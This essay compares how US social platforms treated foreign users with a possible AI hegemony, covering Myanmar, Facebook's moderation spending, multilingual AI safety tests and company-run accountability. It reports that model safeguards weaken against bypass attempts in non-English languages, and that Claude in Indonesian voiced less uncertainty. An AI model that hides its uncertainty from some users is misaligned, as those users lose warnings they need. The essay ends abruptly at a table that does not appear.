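# Foreign Subjects of AI Hegemony and the Limits of the Social Platform Precedent

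## How US platforms governed foreign users, and what AI hegemony would change

AI hegemony means that one state and its firms control the most capable AI systems and other countries depend on them. A foreign subject of that hegemony is someone who is not a citizen of that state and has no vote over its AI systems, but whose life those systems shape. Examples would be a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital runs on an American model and a translator in São Paulo whose clients have switched to that model.

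No country has yet lived under a complete AI hegemony, so people trying to predict how foreigners would fare under one usually look to social media. For about two decades, a few US companies, chiefly Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, decided what billions of people in other countries could post and read. Those people could not vote in the United States or remove the companies' managers. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) treat that record as a warning, because social media companies also began by promising power to their users. However, they write mostly about American users and American law. Whether the record predicts how foreigners would fare under AI hegemony depends on why the platforms treated foreigners as they did.

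### American rules for foreign speech

The companies' freedom began with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996. It shields an online service from most liability for what its users post, and protects it when it takes posts down. A company could therefore delete a great deal or almost nothing and rarely be penalised under US law. For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed the people who made that choice at YouTube and Facebook.

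Nicole Wong, a lawyer who specialised in the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, joined Google in 2004 and took charge of YouTube's rules after Google bought the site in 2006. Facebook had no specialist policy team until November 2009, five years after its founding. It then hired another lawyer, Jud Hoffman, whose group tidied an internal draft of about 15,000 words and published a set of Community Standards. Twitter preferred to leave posts alone except in limited circumstances. At all three companies, American lawyers versed in American free-speech law oversaw the policy. Commercial interests limited both what the companies allowed and how much they deleted, because advertising paid for the services and users who met too much violence or too much deletion would spend less time on them. By about 2020 Facebook's rules covered nearly two and a half billion people,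 a third of the world's population, according to Thai in *Facebook's Speech Code and Policies*.

Wong soon ran into people who did not share the assumptions behind the rules. In November 2006 the Thai government announced that it would block YouTube unless Google removed twenty videos. Some broke YouTube's own terms, but others showed doctored pictures of the King with feet on his head, an insult that can bring fifteen years in prison in Thailand. At first Wong thought the videos looked like a stupid cartoon. After a trip to Thailand, where some people wept as they talked about the insults, Wong and colleagues agreed to hide the videos from viewers inside the country, though not videos that criticised the military. In March 2007 a Turkish court ordered YouTube blocked over a parody of the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and Google offered to hide, in Turkey only, the videos that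 broke Turkish law. When the Turkish government later demanded their removal worldwide, Google refused and Turkey blocked the site. In 2012 the US government asked YouTube to reconsider hosting *Innocence of Muslims*, a film that had provoked violence abroad. YouTube kept the film up except in Libya and Egypt, where it had already restricted it temporarily.

Commentators usually take three lessons from this history. The first is neglect, in which a company spends less on the safety of users who bring it little revenue or political pressure. The standard example is Myanmar, where Facebook had few moderators who could read Burmese while hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on the service. The second is quasi-accountability, in which a company has to explain itself to outsiders who cannot punish or remove it. Published rules are a mild form of this, but an incomplete one because companies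 rewrote them on their own initiative and kept the detailed versions secret from users, as *But Facebook's Not a Country* recounts. The third is regulatory pushback, in which a host state (one whose people use a service supplied from another country) tries to change the provider's conduct through law, fines or bans. Thailand and Turkey were early cases. The European Union has since gone much further with its privacy law, and Sanders and Schneier observe that American companies now work hard to limit the data they collect, but only from people in the EU.

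### Hegemony as a matter of degree

The definition of AI hegemony combines control and dependence, which can vary separately. Control is the hegemon's share of frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) and of the means to make them. Dependence is what everyone else would lose if the hegemon withheld those models or offered them on worse terms. A state could hold every frontier model and still have little power over a country that managed well with older ones.

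Control is already lopsided. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the following figures for 2025.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The American lead is thus much larger in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, than in the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also finds a large American lead in compute. Using customs records, it estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also measures ownership, which differs from location because companies can own data centres abroad. Five US firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's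 AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Dependence is harder to measure. In the United Nations panel's judgement, most governments rely on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt, and many rich countries lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) regards dependence on US and Chinese technology as unavoidable. It advises middle-sized countries to manage that dependence by specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two leaders, pooling sovereignty with others, or spreading the risk across suppliers.

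A country can still do a lot without the most advanced models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found almost no country building every layer of AI for itself, and most national models are far smaller than the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The canton of Ticino adapted one of these smaller models, Switzerland's Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than a model from Meta. Losing access to a frontier model would therefore be an inconvenience for many purposes but serious for others. The US government has already restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models, on 12 June 2026 (Ito, 2026, *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*).

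The present therefore fits the definition only in part. Two states produce nearly all the leading models, a few private firms in each make the decisions, and most other countries buy access or download what the two publish. If this became full hegemony, the hegemon could be China rather than the United States, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. It could also be a coalition, because no single state owns the supply chain. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip inside them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Each of these firms sits at a chokepoint, a place in a supply network whose controller can deny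 others something they need.

Which state or coalition holds the hegemony matters to foreigners. If a coalition included the Netherlands, a Dutch citizen could vote in one of the governing states, while a Kenyan could vote in none of them. Under Chinese hegemony, the lack of a vote would set foreigners apart from citizens less sharply, because Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out either.

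### Who is entitled to a say

Almost everyone lacks a vote in almost every country, and few people consider that unjust. So a foreign subject who objects to having no say over AI needs a principle for deciding who is entitled to a say, and democratic theorists mostly argue about two such principles.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others worse storms. Under the principle, people in the path of the storms should have a say, wherever they live. Many trace the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who recalled a Latin American friend proposing half-seriously that his people should vote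 in US elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

Under the narrower all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it. US export rules, for example, require a Taiwanese company that makes chips with American technology to turn away certain customers, although nobody in Taiwan elected the Congress that authorised those rules. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* makes the legal argument that laws with this reach violate self-determination when they subject peoples to norms they have not freely endorsed. The storm victims in the novel would have no such complaint, because Texas harms them but gives them no orders.

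The two principles classify the foreign subjects of AI differently. The translator in São Paulo, who has lost work to an American model but never uses it, is clearly affected but not bound by any American rule. The nurse in Nairobi has to work within the limits set by the model's makers. Whether that counts as subjection depends partly on whether the hospital could stop using the model. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, an essay on immigration control, defends the view that state coercion needs democratic approval only from people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. If the same standard applied to companies, a Facebook user who could close the account would have a weak claim to a say, while a country that could not function without a foreign model would have a much stronger one.

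Dahl saw that the all-affected principle seems to require a separate electorate for each decision, since people affected by a city's school policy may be unaffected by its zoning. A decision about frontier AI might require the whole world to vote. One reply is that people can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak in a council or a legal duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders, and they report proposals to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They also note that many theorists now apply the principle to companies, whereas Dahl applied it to governments. This extension is important for AI because private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so a principle that covered only governments would miss most of the decisions that foreigners might want to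 influence.

### When a platform lesson carries over

Neither principle helps predict what a hegemon would actually do. The platform record can help, but only where it passes the transfer test. A lesson from platforms applies to AI only if the cause behind it is also at work in AI. Having American companies and foreign users in both cases is not enough. If the cause is about as strong in AI, the precedent holds. If it is weaker, the precedent overstates the danger. If it is stronger, or if AI brings a danger that platforms never posed, the precedent understates the danger. Even if the cause is absent, something else may harm foreign users.

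The test depends on an accurate account of causes, and the evidence for one is thin. The record covers a handful of companies from one country under one body of law, so nobody can vary the causes one at a time. Much of what outsiders know about motives comes from former executives, who may understate how much budgets, rather than principles, shaped their decisions.

Foreign users of a platform live under the home country's values, as Thai viewers did until Google gave way. This precedent holds for AI and, if anything, understates the problem. It arose because the law left the rules to private companies, and the companies left them to staff trained in one country's legal culture. Both conditions are present in AI. Private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, as the United Nations panel notes, and nearly all of the leading firms are in two countries. AI firms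 may have less legal freedom than the platforms, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users write, and an AI model writes its own answers. A Canadian tribunal has already held Air Canada to a promise that its chatbot made to a customer. But AI also adds a cause that the platforms lacked. A language model composes the text itself, whereas Thai users of YouTube made their own videos, in Thai, and the company only decided which to remove. Developers also train and test their models on a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

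Other lessons are harder to judge because AI may differ from social media in five ways. Some would improve foreigners' position, and others would worsen it.

A user or country that switches from an AI service to the next-best alternative could lose more or less than one that left a social platform. People who left Facebook lost touch with the friends who stayed, which doesn't happen when someone changes chatbots. But a company that has rebuilt its work around one model may lose a great deal by switching.

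Competing services should help foreign users. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can run it, and the developer cannot take it back. Analysts at ORF Middle East judge that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American ones.

Most host states would probably have less leverage. Turkey could block YouTube and lose little more than access to videos, but a government that blocked a frontier model might set back its own industry, and the provider would know it. States that control a chokepoint are better placed. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* doubts that other countries trust American promises of access, and expects that without trust, mutual leverage will matter more than assurances.

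AI makes matters worse for anyone without such leverage, because a country may come to need foreign models to grow its economy and defend its computer networks. The platforms also had no armed force. Facebook could delete a foreigner's account, but a state that led the world in AI might use the technology to strengthen its army. People threatened by that army could invoke the all-subjected principle far more easily than any Facebook user could.

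## Neglect of foreign users: its causes and whether AI repeats it

Neglect on social platforms began with the practical problem that a company has to moderate each language separately. It needs people who can read the language to review the posts that users report. It also needs examples in that language to train classifiers, which are programs that flag likely violations, and it has to translate the menus, including the form for reporting a post. The reviewers' workload grows with the number of posts, but most of the rest costs about the same for one million users as for a hundred million, so languages with few users cost more per user.

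A company that cared only about profit would pay this fixed cost if it expected to lose more by not paying. It might lose revenue because users or advertisers left, or get into trouble with legislators and the press. A company funded by advertising earns little from a user in a poor country, and the legislators who can hurt it most are in its home state, so it would pay for a small language in a poor and distant country last.

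### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar came online fast. In 2012 only 1.1% of its people used the internet. The government opened the phone market the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Many people used no other site. Yet Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that in 2014 only one of Facebook's reviewers, a contractor in Dublin, could read Burmese. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but they worked in English. The form for reporting a post was also in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak.

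Facebook then hired more Burmese speakers, slowly at first. The last count below comes from Warofka (2018), a Facebook manager, in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*.

| | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
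| November 2018 | 99 | 18 million (June figure) | about 180,000 |

Software could not fill the gap. Myanmar had not adopted Unicode, the standard way of encoding text, so Facebook's programs often misread Burmese script. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, and users reported the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, Facebook was finding 63% itself.

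Facebook could easily have afforded more reviewers. Its outsourced reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned between $850 and $1,000 a month, so wages for a hundred of them would be at most $1.2 million a year, or about seven cents for each user in Myanmar. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. Contractors' fees, managers and software would add to the cost, but probably not enough to make it a serious expense. The fixed cost may explain why Burmese came behind other languages, but not why Facebook kept neglecting it after years of warnings.

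Those warnings came from people with little power over the company. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, told a Facebook vice president in California about the problem, and was put in touch with a project for bringing the internet to poor countries. Two other outsiders gave talks at the company's headquarters in 2015. Myanmar's government had only slightly more success. After a false rumour on Facebook and elsewhere set off deadly riots in 2014, the government asked a consultant to contact the company. The consultant couldn't get through at first, and the government briefly blocked the site. Facebook then agreed to take complaints by email, but the government had to translate the posts into English.

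In 2018 Facebook came under pressure from people it found harder to ignore. In March the chairman of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar publicly criticised the company. In April Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared before US senators and promised dozens more Burmese speakers. In August the mission published its report, and on the same day, according to CyberScoop, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief and dozens of pages and accounts. This sequence suggests that publicity and political pressure got Facebook to act when private warnings had not. But some 700,000 Rohingya had recently fled the country, and the scale of the catastrophe may also have influenced Facebook's managers.

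Accounts of Myanmar sometimes blame Facebook for more than the U.N. investigators did. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes the mission's chairman telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role". He said this five months before the mission's report came out, and the remark is easily mistaken for one of its findings. In the report, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, the mission called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". It also asked for an independent investigation into Facebook's part in the violence.

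The other main inquiry was by BSR, a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR interviewed 60 people there and kept editorial control. Warofka accepted BSR's conclusion that Facebook had not done enough before 2018. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the press treated this as a fuller confession than the assessment contained. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* attributes much of the harm to conditions in the country, where most people were new to the internet and a minority set out to incite violence. Facebook's neglect made incitement easier, but the company did not create the hatred of the Rohingya.

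Adding reviewers has not ended the problem either. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that a year of monitoring found 232 Facebook posts with hate speech serious enough to warrant action.

### Where the money went

The Facebook Papers, internal documents that a former employee leaked in 2021, suggest that Myanmar was an extreme case of a general policy. According to Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for identifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to all other countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a similar split of 84% and 16% from an internal summary of 2020. Both figures cover only misinformation, not Facebook's whole safety budget. Facebook objected that the 87% figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad.

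Revenue explains only part of this split. More than half of Facebook's revenue in early 2021 came from outside the United States, so if the company had divided its effort in proportion to revenue, about half would have gone abroad. Poverty does not fully explain the split either, since France and Italy shared the 16% with India. American politics probably accounts for much of the rest. Russia had used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election, and senators were still questioning Zuckerberg about it in 2018, while no foreign parliament could put as much pressure on the company.

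India is a useful check on the explanation, because it had hundreds of millions of Facebook users, more than any other country, and Facebook's managers put it in their top tier for risk, alongside the United States and Brazil. It still did not receive the spending that the United States did. Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Hindi until 2018 or in Bengali until 2020, according to a company source cited in The Core's *What Meta (formerly Facebook) Knew About India*. Classifiers for incitement to violence in those two languages followed only in early 2021. *Facebook grapples with Indian hate army* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021) describes the effect on users. In February 2019, a Facebook researcher opened an account as if living in Kerala and followed every recommendation for three weeks. Hate speech and misinformation flooded the account.

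### One model, many languages

An AI developer can add a language more cheaply than a social platform can. It trains a single model on text in many languages, and much of what the model learns from English, such as how to solve an equation, carries over to the others. The model can therefore answer in Burmese without the developer first hiring a team of Burmese readers.

The laboratories' own tests show how much performance varies by language. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model answered 94.8% of school science questions correctly in English, but 86.5% when they were translated into Swahili and 65.8% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for the Claude models on a broad test of knowledge. The table below shows all the results as a percentage of the same model's English score.

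| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 91% | 69% |
| Best Claude model listed in October 2025 | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Weakest Claude model listed in October 2025 | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, November 2026 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The tests differ from year to year, so small changes mean little, but the best models have clearly almost closed the gap on questions of this kind. The gap is still wide for Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. A Nigerian clinic that works in Yoruba and chooses it to save money therefore gives up more quality than an American company that makes the same choice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found speakers of languages with little digital text can also pay more for each useful answer.

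Swahili and Yoruba are also large languages, with tens of millions of speakers each. Anthropic's table covers only 14 languages besides English. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports results from AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages. The results show a clear gap in performance that followed the amount of digital text in each language. Adan and colleagues point out that many AfroBench tasks were adapted from English, and awkward adaptation may account for some of the gap.

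A model can also score well in a language and still serve its speakers differently. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarises Anthropic's July 2026 research on the values Claude expresses in different languages. Claude tended to challenge the user's assumptions in English, but in Indonesian it tended to carry out the request without mentioning its own uncertainty. An Indonesian user would get fewer hints that an answer might be wrong, and a test of knowledge would not detect this.

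### Checking that a model is safe

A developer can thus offer a language without employing anyone who reads it, but it still needs such people to find out whether the model is safe in that language. The national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, tried to test this together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards, and speakers of each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

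On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all scored within about 10 to 15% of it. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. These differences are modest and are based on a single run per language and few judges.

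The institutes also asked whether another AI model could do the judging, which would remove most of the cost of checking a new language. The model's judgments differed from those of the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, an Indian language. The most common discrepancy was that the model passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content. For now, a developer that wants reliable results in Telugu has to pay people who read Telugu, much as Facebook needed people who read Burmese.

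*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that found a sharper contrast. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 75 harmful requests in English and the same 75 in each of five Asian and African languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, which is still less than half the rate in the other languages. A program translated the requests and another labelled the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. All three models are also far weaker than those now in wide use, and the gap may have narrowed since.

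Research on the safety of language models is mostly about English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications in the field, which found a persistent and growing gap between languages. Developers do not seem to have made up for this gap. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English and that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages.

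The Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers, with full testing for a few, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for the rest. Facebook sorted countries into similar tiers. But one important cause of neglect is different for AI. A hateful post in Burmese mostly endangered people in Myanmar, whereas a model that gives dangerous help in a small language could endanger anyone, including Americans, because an attacker can choose which language to use. The Forum therefore wants tests of resistance to such attacks to cover more languages than other tests do.

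Developers therefore have a selfish reason to care about small languages when the danger is a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. They have much less reason when the harm stays local, as with bad advice to a suicidal teenager or a rumour about an ethnic minority. The data researchers have examined fit this pattern. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked claims of multilingual coverage one language at a time and found that many did not hold. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in the African languages they studied. Laboratories may hold private data that would fill such gaps, but users cannot tell.

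### Paying customers and distant politicians

Facebook earned its money from advertisers, who valued an American's attention far more than a Burmese user's, but AI companies sell subscriptions and charge for use. A bank in Jakarta that pays the American price brings the developer as much revenue as a bank in Ohio, and it can cancel if the model handles Indonesian badly. Companies and well-off people abroad should therefore suffer less neglect than Facebook's foreign users did.

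This helps only those who pay. The nurse's hospital in Nairobi chooses and pays for the model, but the patients, who are not the developer's customers, suffer if it misinterprets a symptom described in Kikuyu. People who use free versions bring in little money, and if developers fund those versions with advertising, American users will again bring in more than others.

Political pressure on AI companies still comes mainly from their home countries, and an American senator has no more reason to ask about Kikuyu in 2026 than about Burmese in 2014. Other governments have begun to raise the issue themselves. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, the signatories recognised a need for better performance in more languages and for safety tests in neglected ones. India can get companies to sign such a statement because its market is enormous, but most countries whose languages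 need this attention could not.

### Small states

Neglect affects governments and international bodies as well as users. Myanmar's officials needed a consultant to reach Facebook at all. According to The Intercept (2018), Facebook five times dismissed United Nations investigators who reported calls to murder a human rights worker.

An AI developer may have to make similar decisions about whom to listen to and whom to warn. Suppose its staff notice a gang using a model to defraud pensioners in a small country. They can close the accounts, but the local police won't know about the gang unless someone tells them. Large states have safety institutes whose staff already know people at the AI laboratories, while many small states have no obvious office for the developer to call.

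Kenya is better placed than most, as the only African member of the international network of safety institutes. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya's institute wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in a joint test of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Kenya's tasks covered local dangers such as phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Canada did not run models either, so wealth does not determine a country's role. Automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues also found that none of the African benchmarking projects they studied documented access to a model before its release. The projects' findings could reach developers only once the public was using the model.

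Local conditions also change how dangerous an answer is. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where information that is fairly harmless elsewhere could significantly help an attacker. If testers assume American or European controls, they will underestimate the danger to that country.

Defensive help is likely to follow the same order. When a model finds flaws in widely used software, its developer can't warn everyone at once without also informing attackers. Developers have already given selected partners early access to their strongest cyber models. A developer would naturally begin with its largest customers and its home state's agencies. A small country's electricity company is neither, and it may still be running the faulty software when attackers learn of the flaw.

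AI companies therefore have the same incentive to neglect foreign users, although paying customers abroad will be affected less. The language bottleneck applies to AI only in part. A Yoruba speaker today gets far better service from the best AI models than a Burmese speaker got from Facebook in 2014, but is still much less likely than an American to use a model that someone has tested for the dangers where they live.

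## Company-run accountability: boards, audits and outside testing

In 2018, United Nations investigators criticised Facebook's conduct in Myanmar. The same year, Facebook announced plans for an outside body to review its decisions about users' posts. This Oversight Board has since ruled on cases from Iran, Cambodia and Brazil, and no other platform has set up anything like it. AI companies have their own arrangements, including published safety rules, a trust with power over one company's directors, and tests by a foreign government.

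Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability requires standards that both sides accept, information about whether the powerful have met them, and sanctions if they have not. A company that publishes reports but faces no penalty for what they reveal meets only part of this definition. A government that punishes a foreign company simply because it can is not holding the company to account either, because the company has broken no accepted standard.

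Under the all-affected principle, people affected by the decisions of the powerful may hold them to account. Another view gives that right to whoever delegated the power. The World Bank, for example, answers mainly to the governments that fund it and much less to the poor people its loans affect. Facebook's foreign users never delegated power to the company, so they can only argue that its decisions affect them.

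At home, a company has to answer to regulators, courts and shareholders, although shareholders rarely object to profitable conduct that harms outsiders. Grant and Keohane found that companies operating abroad had little to fear except lost customers and bad publicity, but they wrote before the European Union passed binding rules for platforms. Where no such rules exist, a foreigner's position depends on whether company-run arrangements let them file a complaint, obtain information or penalize the company.

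### Meta's Oversight Board

Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Facebook's parent company, Meta, funds the Board through a trust and appoints the trustees. Meta also chose the first co-chairs and helped them pick the other founding members. It has less influence over appointments now that, under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), the members vote on new candidates and the managers of the Board's own company appoint those who win a majority. The membership must cover seven world regions, and each standard panel includes someone from the region the case concerns. The trustees cannot remove a member because of a ruling.

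Registered users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can appeal to the Board, whether they posted the content or reported it. People without accounts cannot, so a Rohingya villager endangered by other people's posts would have had to join Facebook to appeal. The Board chooses which cases to hear. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. On broader matters, such as the wording of the rules, the Board can only make recommendations, and Meta has 60 days to reply.

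In 2023, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but declined the Board's advice to suspend his account.

The Oversight Board decides very few of the cases that users send it. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half of the 65 were summary decisions, which deal briefly with posts on which Meta has already reversed itself. The United States and Canada supplied 33% of the appeals and Europe 25%. Only 7% came from Central and South Asia, even though that region includes India, and 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa. Fewer people in those regions probably know about the Board or expect it to help. They are unlikely to have fewer grievances, given how little Facebook spent on moderating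 their languages.

A single case can still help many people if Meta changes the rule behind it. Meta used to remove more posts over the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", than over any other word. After it adopted most of the Board's advice, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. Pressure from the Board can also reduce neglect. The Board persuaded Meta to commission a study of how it had moderated posts about the May 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. BSR, the non-profit that had examined Facebook's role in Myanmar, found that moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, partly because Meta lacked staff with the right language skills. Meta then said it would hire more.

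How often Meta follows the Oversight Board's advice depends on what counts as following it. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* puts the figure at 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report breaks this down further, as of August 2025.

| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
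| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence thus shows at least partial implementation for only about a third of the recommendations. Meta also decides for itself when to stop work on one. The Board wanted the company to replace CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to track what spread on Facebook, with a tool at least as good. Its test was whether at least 75% of researchers surveyed said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described various improvements and closed the item as complete, but mentioned no such survey.

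Transparency reports give outsiders some information, but Meta decides what most of them cover. In 2022 the accounting firm EY checked the figures in one of Meta's global enforcement reports and found them fairly stated, but that finding did not show whether Meta was counting the right things. When the Oversight Board asked how many accounts Meta had restricted in each region and country, Meta pointed to the reports it publishes under EU law, so a user in Kenya learns less than one in Ireland. In October the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta often cites totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but has no public measure of how well it protects elections. The Board had asked for such a measure after Brazil's 2022 election. In 2026, with Brazil voting again, Meta's fraud controls wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

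The Board's future is uncertain. Meta cannot take back money it has put into the trust, but it can stop adding more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding, was referring fewer cases, and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May the Board announced that it had funding through 2028 but did not disclose the amount. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts it at $13 million, compared with earlier commitments of $130 million and $150 million. Yet the Board has taken on more work. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* explains that users could previously appeal over a post but not over the loss of an account. The Board took its first case about an account ban this year, and in June it raised concerns about due process.

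### What AI companies publish and promise

The Board also wants to work with AI companies, but Quartz (2026) reports that Meta has not moved forward with the idea. AI companies mostly rely on documents they write themselves.

One form of company-run accountability is the safety framework, in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. This gives outsiders a standard for judging the company, but the company can lower that standard. In 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some American states now require large developers to publish frameworks but leave enforcement to state officials, so a reader in Nairobi who spotted a breach would depend on those officials to act.

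The system cards that companies publish when they release a model report test results, which can be useful to foreigners. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, for example, included scores for Swahili and Yoruba. But OpenAI chose the languages, and the card contained nothing about Kikuyu.

Companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. Foreigners have had a small part in shaping these documents. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people around the world and changed its Model Spec in response to some of their views. An earlier Anthropic experiment, in which members of the public helped write a constitution, included only Americans.

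Outsiders can check whether a company follows these documents more easily than they could check whether Facebook followed its rules. Facebook users saw what happened to their own posts but knew little about how the company treated other people's. Anyone with access to an AI model can ask it the same question a thousand times, in several languages, and compare the answers with what the company promised. Researchers in Lagos can do this without the developer's permission, although they cannot test models the company has not released.

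Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to a sanction. Its trustees have no direct financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board, so they could get its management replaced. The Oversight Board has no such power over Meta. The trustees are supposed to serve Anthropic's mission of benefiting humanity, which includes foreigners, but they choose their own successors and foreigners have no vote. Grant and Keohane would call this delegation to trustees, who use their own judgement and answer for whether they have served the purpose of their office. In this case, though, Anthropic designed the office, and its terms can be amended.

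The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France announced on 9 November 2026, gives foreign governments a role. In its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, and that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Ten companies and six countries signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the Call lacks enforcement power.

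Platforms made similar promises in the Christchurch Call of 2019, after a gunman livestreamed an attack on mosques in New Zealand. That agreement was also voluntary.

The table shows what these arrangements offer a foreigner who owns no shares in the company and holds no public office.

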